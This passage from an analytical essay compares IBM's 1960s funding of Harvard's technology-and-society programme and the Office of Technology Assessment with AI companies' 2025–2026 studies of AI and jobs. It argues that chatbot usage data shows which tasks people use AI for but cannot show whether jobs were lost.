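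The large IBM contingent included Charles DeCarlo, the company's director of education, who often spoke in public about feelings and values that nobody could measure. Shanley infers from DeCarlo's position and interests that he probably played a central part in the decision to fund Harvard. A company takes a much bigger risk with monthly debates among professors than with a comedy whose script it can read beforehand. IBM's engineers could not control the seminar's conclusions, but they had helped make technology and social change a subject that professors met to discuss.

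### Who ran the Harvard programme

*IBM Gives Harvard $5 Million Grant For Study of Effects of Automation*, Hertzberg's article in the student newspaper, listed four probable subjects for the new Harvard University Program on Technology and Society: methods of forecasting technology, effects on labour and the structure of industry, changing skills and their consequences for schools, and international competition. George Baker, dean of the Business School, led a faculty committee of ten that would run the programme and appoint its director. Its members included Brooks and John Dunlop, one of the country's leading labour economists. The plans included conferences to present the findings and "suggested action programs" to businessmen and officials.

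Within a year Harvard had added a 29-member advisory committee. The Harvard Crimson reported that it would help evaluate and communicate the results. Marvin Bower, head of the management consultants McKinsey, chaired it. The members included executives from Xerox, Lockheed, Polaroid and Continental Oil, and the president of the broadcaster CBS. George Meany and Walter Reuther, the two most powerful union leaders in the country, also served, as did Arthur Goldberg, a Supreme Court justice who had been a union lawyer and Secretary of Labor.

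Harvard gave union leaders seats on the advisory committee, but a separate committee of deans and professors decided which research to fund. As director, Harvard chose Emmanuel Mesthene, a philosopher who had worked at RAND, a research institute that did much of its work for the Air Force. Both committees met under him, and he would do most of the public speaking.

### What happened to the question of jobs

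In The Harvard Crimson's *Technology Makes Us 'Individuals'*, published about four years into the programme, Mesthene recalled that Harvard had at first rejected an IBM grant to study the effects of automation on employment. The university thought the subject too narrow, and accepted the grant once the subject was broadened to automation and society.

If Mesthene remembered correctly, IBM asked about jobs and Harvard preferred to study something else. This is the opposite of what we would expect if sponsors steer scholars away from awkward subjects. Mesthene is the only source for the story, and it reflected well on his programme because it showed Harvard telling IBM what to do. It is still plausible, because warnings like Snyder's were reaching Congress in 1963 and IBM had good reason to want respected economists to check them.

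The broader subject benefited both sides, whether or not anyone planned it that way. It gave Harvard's schools of law, education, medicine and divinity something to study, and it made a damaging result less likely for IBM. A study of employment can find that computers put clerks out of work, whereas a study of technology and society will almost always find some good and some bad.

Jobs remained part of the programme at first. Two of Hertzberg's four subjects concerned labour or skills, and both were still on the list when the advisory committee formed. By then Mesthene could name two professors at work, the economist John Meyer and Paul Lawrence, who studied behaviour in organisations, but no finished project, because, he said, "We're too young for that."

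*Harvard University Program on Technology and Society (II.)*, by a Czech reviewer who signed as J. O., summarises the programme's annual report for 1965 to 1966. The programme thought it unlikely that large parts of the population would become unemployed, and saw no evidence that mechanisation and automation were steadily shrinking the workforce. It also said that useful public building and similar work could hold unemployment down.

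Congress's Commission, which included union presidents, reached nearly the same conclusion in February 1966, so IBM's money is not needed to explain Harvard's. But the Commission proposed remedies more specific than anything in J. O.'s summary of the Harvard chapter on employment.

IBM knew which offices had installed its computers and when, so it could have helped researchers run a better test, comparing clerks in those offices with clerks in offices still waiting for computers. Feigenbaum and Gross did something close to this sixty years later with telephone exchanges. Hertzberg's list of planned subjects includes no such study, and IBM's customers might well have refused to take part.

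The programme kept work among its subjects after 1966. In 1969 it published *Technology and Work*, a review of research in a series that also covered biomedicine, values, cities and politics. By then, however, Mesthene was drawing attention to a different subject.

### Mesthene on technology and choice

Emmanuel Mesthene's general theory is still taught. Grinnell College's course notes, *Evolution of Technology* (2014), quote its sequence of steps from his 1969 essay "The Role of Technology in Society". A technical advance creates a chance to reach some goal that people want. To take the chance, they usually have to change how they organise themselves. The change disrupts existing arrangements, and other goals that those arrangements served then suffer.

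Suppose a bank buys a computer to clear cheques overnight, and has to break up its bookkeeping department to get the faster service. School-leavers had learned the business in that department, and some of them had risen to manage a branch. On Mesthene's account, the computer brought both the faster service and the loss of this training, and the sensible response is to find another way of training managers.

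This account allows for real harm, which makes it a clear improvement on the pamphlets of the 1950s. But because the harm in this account comes from old arrangements that no longer fit, the remedy is always to adjust those arrangements. People who accept it are unlikely to consider delaying the machine or choosing a different one.

In the annual report for 1967 to 1968, Mesthene and his colleagues concluded that technology had made American society so rich and complex that most people had more personal choice, wider experience and a stronger sense of their own worth than ever before. Mesthene said this was probably the first age in which "such high proportions of people have felt like individuals". He compared the average resident of an urban ghetto with an eighteenth-century factory worker who, "so far as we know", had no such feeling of worth.

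As evidence for the feeling, he cited the demands that people in the ghettos were making on society. The sociologist Edward Shils, another member of the group, agreed and saw a danger. People were demanding more just as governments were losing authority, which raised the "probability of public disorder". But people also make demands when they have lost something, and according to Bowen's account of Black workers' move to the cities, part of the anger in those neighbourhoods was about work.

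Mesthene did worry about democracy. He said governing would depend more and more on "technocrats", whom citizens could hold to account only by working harder to understand them. If "direct participation is becoming less relevant" in a society where causes lie far from their effects, he wrote, people would have to invent new democratic processes, which would be perhaps the major intellectual challenge of the time.

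### McDermott and "laissez innover"

The fiercest reply came from John McDermott, who taught social science at the State University of New York. His essay "Technology: The Opiate of the Intellectuals" (1969) reviewed the same annual report for the New York Review of Books and appeared less than two weeks after the first Moon landing. The historian Patrick McCray notes in *Technology - Still an Opiate?* that McDermott targeted Mesthene's own section of the report and objected to its "extravagant optimism".

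The Awl's *A Theory of Technology* reprinted long passages in which McDermott set out the doctrine he was attacking. He wrote that its believers treat innovation as earlier economists treated the market, expecting it to produce the greatest social good if left free. They hold that any damage is temporary, that more technology will and should repair it, and that attempts to restrain technology are self-defeating. He called this doctrine "laissez innover", after laissez-faire, and in the end described it as a right-wing ideology.

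McDermott then attacked the idea that technical experts have no interests of their own. The optimists held that experts gain their positions by solving particular problems, so they can't form a class that wants power for itself. McDermott answered that if experts are the creative part of society, everyone else must be a burden on it, a convenient belief for people at the top. He argued that equal opportunity only feeds trained talent into the old hierarchy and strengthens it. He also argued that technology was creating its own working class and managing class, and he expected conflict between them. He admitted that his evidence for this was inadequate.

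McDermott's main example was the Vietnam War. American forces fed intelligence of very mixed quality into a computer, which assigned probabilities to possible bombing targets. The procedure looked rational and supposedly prevented random raids. McDermott argued that it also hid a judgement about whose lives mattered little, in language that ordinary soldiers and voters could not follow. Mesthene had worried about experts whose work nobody could check, and McDermott now had an actual case.

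"Laissez innover" is an unfair description of Mesthene, though. He thought that modern technology needed a larger public sector and a restructuring of political institutions. He also took part in the discussions that led Congress to set up its own office for examining new technologies, which someone who wanted to leave innovation alone would be unlikely to do. McDermott's complaint about abstraction was stronger. He wanted people to study particular machines and ask who used them on whom, a question that a theory of "technology" in general cannot answer.

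Anthologies for students have printed McDermott's essay beside Mesthene's. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan reassessed it in *Looking Back in Order to Move Forward* (2010), and McDermott replied to her. In *The Technologists' Siren Song*, McCray applied McDermott's phrase "laissez innover" to Google's Eric Schmidt and other writers on the internet, and took it to mean the view of innovation that suits those who produce it.

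### Conflicts of values

A few years later, another critic in The New York Review of Books made a more exact objection in an essay on Mesthene's book. The critic argued that Mesthene assumed Americans already agreed on their goals, and so left out political conflict and treated technology as a force to which society could only respond. When Mesthene discussed religion, he described technology's effects on belief but never the reverse. Yet in his own account of the programme, listed by RAND's *An experiment in understanding*, he had promised that it would also study the effects of social change on technology.

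Someone close to the programme had complained of this gap years earlier. J. O. mentions two comments on the first annual report that the advisory committee did not approve, one of which criticised the programme for limiting itself to problems that involved no conflict of values. J. O. doesn't say who wrote it, though a committee member is the most likely author. The writer may have been thinking of disputes such as who should pay for displacement. Even when a bank and its clerks know how many of them a computer will replace, they can still disagree about who should bear the cost, and research cannot settle that disagreement.

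The programme did list some questions of this kind in its next report. It asked whether democracy needs a free market or whether the two had merely grown up together, and it noted that large technical projects such as Apollo were pushing government towards central control. It also proposed a study of how electronic equipment threatened privacy by gathering data about individuals, an awkward subject for IBM, whose machines stored such data. The programme later published *Information Technology in a Democracy*, a collection edited by Alan Westin. The New York Review essayist found that many of its contributors dealt mainly with how information could help administrators make decisions and neglected how it could add to public knowledge.

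The essay contains a good reason for caution about blaming the sponsor for all this. It compared Harvard's work with a study by the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, led by Radovan Richta, a Marxist working in a communist country. IBM had no part in that study. Unlike Mesthene, Richta had a theory of society and an ideal of a better one, yet both men made technology the main cause of social change and nearly ignored political movements. Expert groups that set out to advise governments may tend to write this way, whoever pays them.

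### Whether IBM interfered

Mesthene told the Crimson that IBM had not interfered since the program began in 1964, and had supplied research assistance only when the group asked for it. The known details of the arrangement fit his statement. Professors appointed the director, IBM gave way on the choice of subject, and the group studied some questions that a computer maker was unlikely to choose.

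But he was in a poor position to notice subtler influence. A director whose salary and staff depend on a ten-year grant can tell which projects might cause trouble without being told. Nor would he see what a director chosen differently would have studied. He was also speaking while the money was still arriving, and any other answer would have damaged his own work.

The programme's papers could help show whether IBM influenced its work. *Records of the Program on Technology and Society, 1963-1972 (inclusive)*, an entry in the online archive directory SNAC, describes 40 containers of papers at Harvard, including committee minutes up to 1971 and files on the programme's relations with business. The most useful documents would be any comments from IBM on drafts, or any proposals on employment that the faculty committee rejected, with its reasons. Minutes showing that the committee overruled IBM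 would support Mesthene.

The files may also explain why the programme ended early. It was due to run until 1974 but closed in 1972, with a final review of 285 pages (Harvard University, 1972). Shanley calls the reasons for the early closure "largely speculative". If IBM stopped paying because it disliked the work, that would count as interference, though of a clumsy sort. Harvard may equally have lost interest, or its politics may have changed after the protests of 1969.

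By then more than 200 colleges had made its publications required reading, and the programme had sent thousands of copies of its annual reports to companies and government offices. The historian Matthew Wisnioski has called it the "most prominent voice" in the 1960s debate about technology. The distribution figures don't show what students or officials concluded, but they do show that Mesthene's way of putting the question was hard to avoid, even for those who, like McDermott, thought it wrong.

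IBM's money also had results that a public relations department would not have wanted. Universities including Cornell, Stanford and MIT set up similar programmes, and a founder of Cornell's said that most of them had tried to copy Harvard's successes and learn from its difficulties. Their courses focused heavily on the politics of science and taught students to ask what engineers owed to people outside the laboratory. Over time the field lost touch with the businessmen and engineers who had helped to start it.

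### An assessment office that answered to Congress

The same circle helped create a public alternative. Emilio Daddario, a Democratic congressman from Connecticut, followed the Columbia seminar closely and joined the Harvard programme's steering committee. In 1967 he held a two-day meeting on what he called technology assessment. Mesthene was among the guests, who agreed that assessors should study a technology's "secondary effects" and suggest other ways of reaching the same goal. Two years later the National Academy of Sciences wrote a report on the idea for Daddario. Brooks chose the panel, largely from people he knew through the seminar and its offshoots.

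Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act in 1972, the year the Harvard programme closed. The Act created the Office of Technology Assessment, and Daddario became its first director. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the office. Congressional committee chairmen, the board and the director could each request a study, so the subjects came mostly from legislators, and taxpayers paid for the work.

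IBM funded Harvard's program, but four congressional committees requested the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) study of factory automation. One was the Joint Economic Committee, which had held the 1955 hearings on automation under an earlier name. OTA's interim paper, *Automation and the Workplace* (1983), covered "programmable" automation, meaning robots and other computer-controlled equipment that a factory can set to make different products. The 24-member panel that advised the staff included at least five people from firms that sold such equipment: IBM, General Electric, the machine-tool and robot maker Cincinnati Milacron, and the robotics suppliers Automatix and GCA. It also included the director of the sellers' trade group, the Robot Institute of America; three people from unions, including the Machinists; and Harley Shaiken of MIT, a former machinist who wrote critically about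 how managers used automation.

So the sellers outnumbered the unions by two to one. But the Office invited economists, government statisticians and three union representatives to its July 1982 workshop on labour markets and industrial relations, and nobody from a company. The Office's own staff and contractors did the work, and it took full responsibility for the paper. The panel members could object, but the text didn't need their approval.

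The difference shows in what the Office wrote about jobs. It began with a reassuring argument from two economists' paper for the workshop. They argued that firms can shrink their workforces without mass dismissals, because some workers leave voluntarily every year and firms adopt new machines slowly to avoid the expense of scrapping old ones early. The Office then reported doubts that microelectronics would spread so slowly, citing West Germany, where the number of printers fell by 21.3% between 1970 and 1977 while output per hour rose by 43.5%.

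Those two figures imply that German printers were producing about 13% more than before, if their average hours had not changed (0.787 × 1.435 = 1.13). Output would have had to grow by 43.5% to save every job. Unlike the pamphlets of the 1950s, the Office stated explicitly that a labour-saving process eliminates jobs when the market for the product has stopped growing.

The Office also wrote that the results would depend on how firms designed and installed the equipment, so it treated the outcome as something managers could choose. In its final report the following year, it judged that programmable automation was unlikely to cause much national unemployment in the 1980s but could worsen unemployment in regions that depended on metalworking. The Office was more reassuring than Snyder, but much less reassuring than the pamphlets because it identified where the losses would fall.

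The Office had to rely on the industry for some facts. To show that robots were still rare, it cited the Robot Institute of America, a trade group, which believed that fewer than 5,000 were in use in the United States in 1981. For comparison, it used machine-tool builders' figure of more than 2.6 million machine tools, which works out to less than one robot for every 500. Both numbers were probably about right, and the trade group had good reason to know its own market, but the small number of robots also made them look harmless.

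The Office was free of sponsors, but it still closed in 1995, when a new Republican majority in Congress stopped its funding, partly to show that the legislature could cut its own budget. Unlike a company, a legislature has to hold a public vote to end a programme it dislikes. In 2010 the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, proposed that a network of universities, policy groups and science museums take over the Office's work, according to IEEE-USA InSight.

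### Which routes of influence the cases show

IBM used promotion most plainly in *Desk Set*, where it helped bring a comforting story to a mass audience. The Harvard programme sent out its own reports, but IBM paid to distribute them, and conferences with businessmen and officials were planned from the beginning.

The evidence that IBM chose the questions is mixed. Its engineers helped to start a field of study by founding the Columbia seminar, and its grant enlarged that field, but Harvard rejected the question IBM wanted to ask about jobs. Richta's work also leaves out conflicts of values, so their absence from the Harvard work is weak evidence of IBM's influence. Harvard better fits the pattern of a firm funding experts, although the professors picked Mesthene. IBM gave him a budget and a platform. McDermott, who had neither, had to make his case in a book review. Finding out whether the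 money changed Mesthene's views would require comparing his annual reports with what he wrote before 1964.

There is no evidence here that IBM withheld findings, though the archive is the place to look for it. Who controlled the data mattered little at Harvard, where the scholars wrote mostly about institutions and values. It mattered slightly more at the Office of Technology Assessment, which got its robot count from the people who sold robots.

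## What AI firms' reports on work measure and how they present it

In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment relied on a trade group to learn how many robots American factories were using. AI companies have better figures about their own products because their servers record every request. Since 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have all published studies of work that draw on these records. The studies are good evidence of which tasks people use chatbots for, but poor evidence of whether anyone has lost a job, which is what most readers want to learn from them.

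### How a conversation becomes a statistic

Anthropic (2025), which makes the chatbot Claude, announced its Economic Index in February 2025 as "the clearest picture yet" of how AI was entering real work. The index uses O*NET, a US Labor Department database of the tasks people do in about 800 occupations. Software matches each anonymised conversation with Claude to one of these tasks. If someone asks Claude to find the fault in a web page, for example, that counts as a use of AI in web development.

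The software also labels how the person and Claude worked together. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over the task, either with a single instruction ("translate this document") or with a few corrections along the way ("make it more casual"). It counts as augmentation if the user learns something, works through the task with Claude, or asks for feedback on their own attempt. In the first results, augmentation made up 57% of use and automation 43%.

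On the index's public dashboard, Anthropic explains the labels as whether people "prefer to collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude", so neither label refers to anyone's job. In a call centre or an insurance office, that preference is often the employer's.

The split between automation and augmentation also depends on which customers Anthropic counts. Many companies reach Claude through an API, which lets their software send requests without a person typing them. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of this business traffic was automation, compared with about 50% of use on its chat website. In January 2026 it reported that augmentation had risen to just over half of chats, while automation still dominated API traffic. A study that covers only chats will show more augmentation, because every chat has a person in it.

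Matching conversations to occupations causes a less obvious problem, because the software identifies the occupation that usually does a task, which may not be the user's own. In its June 2026 index report, Anthropic (2026) found that managers made up 23% of the users it surveyed, while management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers were probably using Claude for work that other occupations usually do. When a manager uses it for a job that a junior analyst used to do, the index records one more use of AI in analysis, whether or not the analyst still works at the company.

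### Why usage data cannot show displacement

Suppose each of a call centre's 100 employees has ten conversations a day with a chatbot. In eight of these conversations they talk through a difficult complaint, which counts as augmentation, and in the other two they have it write a standard letter, which counts as automation. The chatbot's maker sees 1,000 conversations a day, 80% of them augmentation.

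The company then buys an AI agent, a program that answers calls by itself, and dismisses 30 people. The other 70 carry on as before. The maker now sees 700 conversations a day, and 80% are still augmentation, so the figure it publishes doesn't change. The total number of conversations has fallen, but it would also fall if some of the staff switched to a rival chatbot. It may not fall at all if the remaining 70 get all the hard calls and ask for help more often.

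The agent's work would appear in API records if the company bought the agent from the same maker and the study covers API traffic. Those records would show that software had answered perhaps 3,000 calls. A second call centre might keep all 100 people and use the same agent for night calls that nobody used to answer, and its records would look identical. A researcher would need both payrolls to tell the two call centres apart. Heavy automation or augmentation in the logs therefore doesn't prove whether jobs have been lost or are safe.

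Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left the company in May 2026, has made the same point. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reported that she had pushed OpenAI to share its data on how people use ChatGPT. But when policymakers approached her at an AI summit in India in February 2026, she had to explain that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT gave only part of the story. Usage data "won't tell you", she said, whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker. This matters a great deal in India, where many people do office work for foreign companies, which could cancel the contracts even if none of the workers had ever used a chatbot.

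Sellers' economists know about this limit but sometimes draw conclusions that ignore it. In the June 2026 report, Anthropic found that in conversations matched to better-paid occupations, Claude wrote about a third more per turn than in the worst-paid occupations, and users took about 50% more turns. Anthropic concluded that if people stay involved in the most valuable tasks, the pattern "looks more labor-augmenting than labor-displacing", but the 70 people left in the call centre would produce the same pattern. Later in the report, Anthropic conceded that "usage data only carries so much information" and said this was why it had begun to survey its users.

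### OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

OpenAI's main study of this kind is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and colleagues including the Harvard economist David Deming. They classified a large sample of messages from the consumer versions of ChatGPT, excluding the versions OpenAI sells to businesses. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. They also sorted messages into asking, doing and expressing. Most work messages fell under doing, which means having ChatGPT produce something, usually a piece of writing.

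Chatterji and colleagues nevertheless emphasised that ChatGPT creates economic value through decision support, which sounds more like asking. They had some grounds, since about two-thirds of the writing requests were to change text the user already had. But an employer that had replaced its copywriters with ChatGPT would most likely have used a business account, so the study would have missed it.

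Microsoft's researchers were more careful about what they could conclude. In *Working with AI* (2025), Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues analysed 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot, separating what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI is doing the work of a trainer. In about 40% of conversations, the user's goal and the AI's action had no work activity in common. The researchers scored each occupation by how much of its work the chatbot could help with or do, and interpreters and translators scored highest.

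Tomlinson and colleagues warned against concluding that high-scoring occupations would lose jobs or pay, because they had no data on what businesses did next. They gave the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. The number of tellers did grow for some decades, but it later fell as customers moved to online banking. Telephone operators also grew in number before they nearly disappeared. News outlets turned the scores into lists of the jobs most at risk, and Microsoft published a further note saying the study had not found that AI would eliminate those jobs.

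Google published the largest of these studies, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, in July 2026. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) classified almost 15 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April. They found AI use in 68% of occupations, which together account for about 88% of American jobs. In the median occupation with any use, people used AI for 21% of its tasks. Fewer than 10% of the conversations about "non-routine cognitive" work were attempts to automate a task from start to finish.

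That last figure covers the work machines have always found hardest, such as testing hypotheses and creative design, and leaves out routine work like data entry. Google also could not see the content of requests sent through its paid API, which includes companies' use of AI through Google Cloud. At Anthropic, that kind of traffic was the most automated. Iscenko and colleagues stated this gap plainly and added that they could say little about whether AI was holding back entry-level hiring.

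In the same summary, they wrote that they had found no evidence in ATLAS that AI was about to cause "massive automation and displacement of white-collar work". This is true, but the sample excludes companies' automated systems and contains no employment records, so it could not have supplied such evidence. Tiku reported that major news outlets repeated Google's conclusion in headlines the day it came out, presenting it as a finding that AI was helping workers and not replacing them.

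Google's summary also left out some of the detail. In the blog post *Understanding the AI economy*, Iscenko and Strand (2026) wrote that AI "is used for only ~21% of tasks" in a typical job. That is the median among occupations where Google saw some use, which excludes the 29% where it saw none. A task also counted once 25 people worldwide had brought it to Gemini, so the figure does not measure how much of a typical worker's week involves AI. Including the excluded occupations would make AI use look even shallower, so not mentioning them was probably just careless simplification.

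### Adding employment figures

Usage data is more useful when researchers rank occupations with it and then check other data to see what happened to the workers. In March 2026 Anthropic published *Labor market impacts of AI*, in which its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory introduced a measure called observed exposure. A task counts if a language model, perhaps with extra software, could in theory at least double its speed, and if people already use Claude for it enough at work. Automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

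If a clerk spent 50% of her time entering data, which Claude's users have automated, 30% writing letters with Claude's help and 20% at a front desk, her occupation would score 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65, or 65%. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers scored 67%. Thirty per cent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero. Massenkoff and McCrory stressed that use lagged far behind potential. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical jobs, but Claude covered only 33%.

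The scores for theoretical potential came from a 2023 paper that Mishkin wrote with Tyna Eloundou and two others, when she and Eloundou worked at OpenAI. Google's economists also cite that paper, so rival sellers share some basic categories. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledged that the scores reflected what models could do in early 2023 and might need updating.

They then used a government household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those who scored zero. The gap had barely changed since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The survey is large enough to detect a change of about one percentage point. A quarter of American workers is roughly 40 million people, so the test could have missed up to 400,000 additional unemployed people.

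These figures would count a dismissed call-centre worker but might miss someone who would have joined the call centre straight from college, because the survey links unemployed people to occupations through their last job. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore looked at hiring separately. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was "just barely" significant. There was no such fall among older workers. They noted that the young people might have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school.

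Anthropic's summary puts the finding on unemployment first and the one on young workers second, a reasonable order given the strength of the evidence. Anthropic also lets outsiders download the index data and draw their own conclusions. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used the data to argue that pay had grown more slowly in exposed occupations, though they too found no detectable effect on employment.

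### Asking users and customers

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to their usage. Ten per cent thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year. Respondents worried more about others, and over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job above 60%. Anthropic gave more prominence to the finding that people who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

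The sample helps explain that optimism. Respondents had to have used Claude at least five times in a few weeks, so the survey left out anyone who had lost a job and stopped using Claude. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic disclosed all this and said the survey did not represent the general population.

Anthropic came closer to the call-centre problem in November 2026 with *Working with AI*, which has the same main title as Microsoft's study but uses a quite different method. Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the companies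 that were hiring less planned to expand with fewer new recruits than they would once have hired, and about a third left posts empty when people resigned.

One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent began checking documents. Another decided it did not need junior analysts because its executives could query the company's database themselves using AI. An index of conversations would record those executives as productive users of AI for data analysis, but it would not show the analysts who were never hired.

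AppSo's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) reported that nine of the companies had also cut outsourcing of work such as software development and customer service. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, added that offshore contractors felt the cuts first. American unemployment figures would not include them. Among uses of AI with a clear gain, AppSo reported that 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited staff. Some employees hid the time they saved, and at one company they wanted to spend their ten spare hours a week walking the dog.

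These interviews address Mishkin's objection better than chat logs can, and their findings on young job-seekers do not flatter the product. But Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so the two-thirds share is not an estimate for the whole economy. Neely called the evidence "a signal rather than a census". All the companies were also Anthropic's customers, and an executive may not want to tell a supplier about layoffs, even in an anonymous interview.

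Anthropic also reported on its own workforce in October 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that in August AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that junior technical staff made up a smaller share of new hires. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reported that this share fell from nearly 30% to 9%. It also cited researchers, interviewed by the Guardian, who doubted Anthropic's motives for publishing weeks before the company might sell shares.

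Wilmers and colleagues suggested that Anthropic "could be a leading indicator" for the rest of the economy. A company that builds AI agents is bound to adopt them early, but its staff can also adapt them in ways that a hospital or a haulage firm could not. Wilmers and colleagues may have intended only to warn about entry-level jobs, but their study also serves as a demonstration of what customers could achieve by buying the same agents.

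### Amodei's forecast and his own economist

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been far more alarming than its economists. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, traced how his forecast has changed. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May 2026 he was more hopeful, arguing that if AI did 90% of a job, people would expand the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he again warned of lasting job losses.

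The argument he made in May, like the National Association of Manufacturers' 1954 pamphlet, leaves out how much sales would have to grow. Some software firms might sell ten times as much, but a payroll department has a limited number of payslips to issue.

Other executives rejected the forecast at once. *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, as saying in June 2025, "We've seen no evidence of this". Lightcap said that OpenAI worked with every kind of business and had yet to see companies replace entry-level jobs wholesale. That may well have been true, but a company can reduce entry-level jobs by no longer recruiting graduates, which would not look like wholesale replacement. Lightcap was also talking about businesses that buy OpenAI's products.

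In July 2026 McCrory, who heads Anthropic's economics team, wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Unemployment stood at 4.2%, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026) reported that he also pointed to job advertisements for software engineers, which had recovered since May 2025 and grown faster than the average. He conceded that young people were finding it harder to get work in occupations exposed to AI, but blamed much of this on a general slowdown in hiring that began in 2022.

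Lichtenberg presented McCrory's essay as a rebuttal of Amodei, but their forecasts mostly cover different years. Amodei's runs to May 2030 and McCrory's to July 2027, so both could be right if the losses come between those dates. McCrory's evidence does count against the early end of Amodei's range, because a year had passed without a rise in unemployment.

They disagree more directly about what kind of technology AI is. McCrory argued that there is no occupation on the Labor Department's list in which Claude handles every task, and that the remaining tasks make the people who can do them more valuable. But an employer can cut jobs without automating a whole occupation. In the call centre, people still handled all the difficult calls, and 30 of them lost their jobs.

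McCrory's forecast is easier to test than Amodei's. McCrory named the signs that would change his mind, such as unemployment in exposed occupations rising relative to other occupations, and set a 12-month limit. Amodei said only what "could" happen within up to five years. The disagreement is some evidence that Anthropic's economists do not simply produce figures to support their chief executive's message. By July, though, reassurance may also have suited the company, which was preparing to sell shares.

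### Three versions of 2030

In September 2026 Anthropic published a model of the American economy in 2030, with an interactive page where readers could enter their own guesses about AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats each job as a bundle of tasks that AI may speed up, take over or leave alone. In the model, displaced workers must look for another occupation, which takes time. Korinek and colleagues chose three cases. In the modest case, AI matters about as much as the internet did. In the substantial case, it can do half of all knowledge work, but many firms have yet to use it. In the extreme case, it does nearly all knowledge work by itself.

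Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents the results to the public under headings about growth, jobs, wages and the division of income between workers and owners of capital. It gives the percentage of income going to each group, which readers can multiply by the size of the economy to get dollar amounts.

| Case in 2030 | Size of the economy | Workers' share | Workers' income | Capital's income |
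|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $33.5 trillion | 60.0% | $20.1 trillion | $13.4 trillion |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion | $13.8 trillion |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion | $15.9 trillion |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion | $24.3 trillion |

In the substantial case the economy gains $2.8 trillion, and workers as a group receive about a tenth of it. In the extreme case the economy gains almost $11 trillion, all of which goes to the owners of capital. Anthropic says that workers' total income is "barely changed" in the extreme case, and it describes the challenge as making sure that people share the benefits broadly. It says much less about workers' small share of the gains in the substantial case, the case closest to what the public expects according to Anthropic's own survey.

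Anthropic surveyed 10,980 Americans about what AI could do, how widely people used it and how long it took to change occupations. It fed the answers into its model, which forecast an economy 10% larger than it would have been without AI and unemployment of about 5%. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) reported that the average respondent "projects" a significant boost in growth, but the growth forecast came from Anthropic's model, based on respondents' guesses about the technology.

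Anthropic's economists openly listed criticisms of the model that they had not yet addressed. These came from 18 outside reviewers, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink, and some thought the modest case understated what was already visible. The model also leaves out government responses. Readers can make AI more capable or speed up its adoption and see unemployment rise, but they cannot test a tax or a law that slows companies down. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, told NPR that in a fast-growing economy "policymakers should get ready to spend".

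### Which remedies the firms propose

In *Constructing the 'Future of Work'* (2021), Lukas Schlogl, Elias Weiss and Barbara Prainsack studied nearly 200 reports by consultancies, governments and others. The reports mostly treated new technology as inevitable. They recommended that workers adapt, above all through education and training, and rarely proposed slower adoption or stronger bargaining rights. AI sellers did not write most of these reports, so a preference for training is not by itself evidence of a seller's influence.

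Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), published in October, set out nine policy ideas. Training still came first, with a proposal to pay employers about $10,000 a year for each trainee. The company grouped the ideas by how badly AI might disrupt work, and said that they were not necessarily its own positions. Faster permits for data centres and power lines clearly were its position, since it had long lobbied for them, and it listed them among the policies that made sense in nearly every scenario. It also said that taxes on computing power or on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue.

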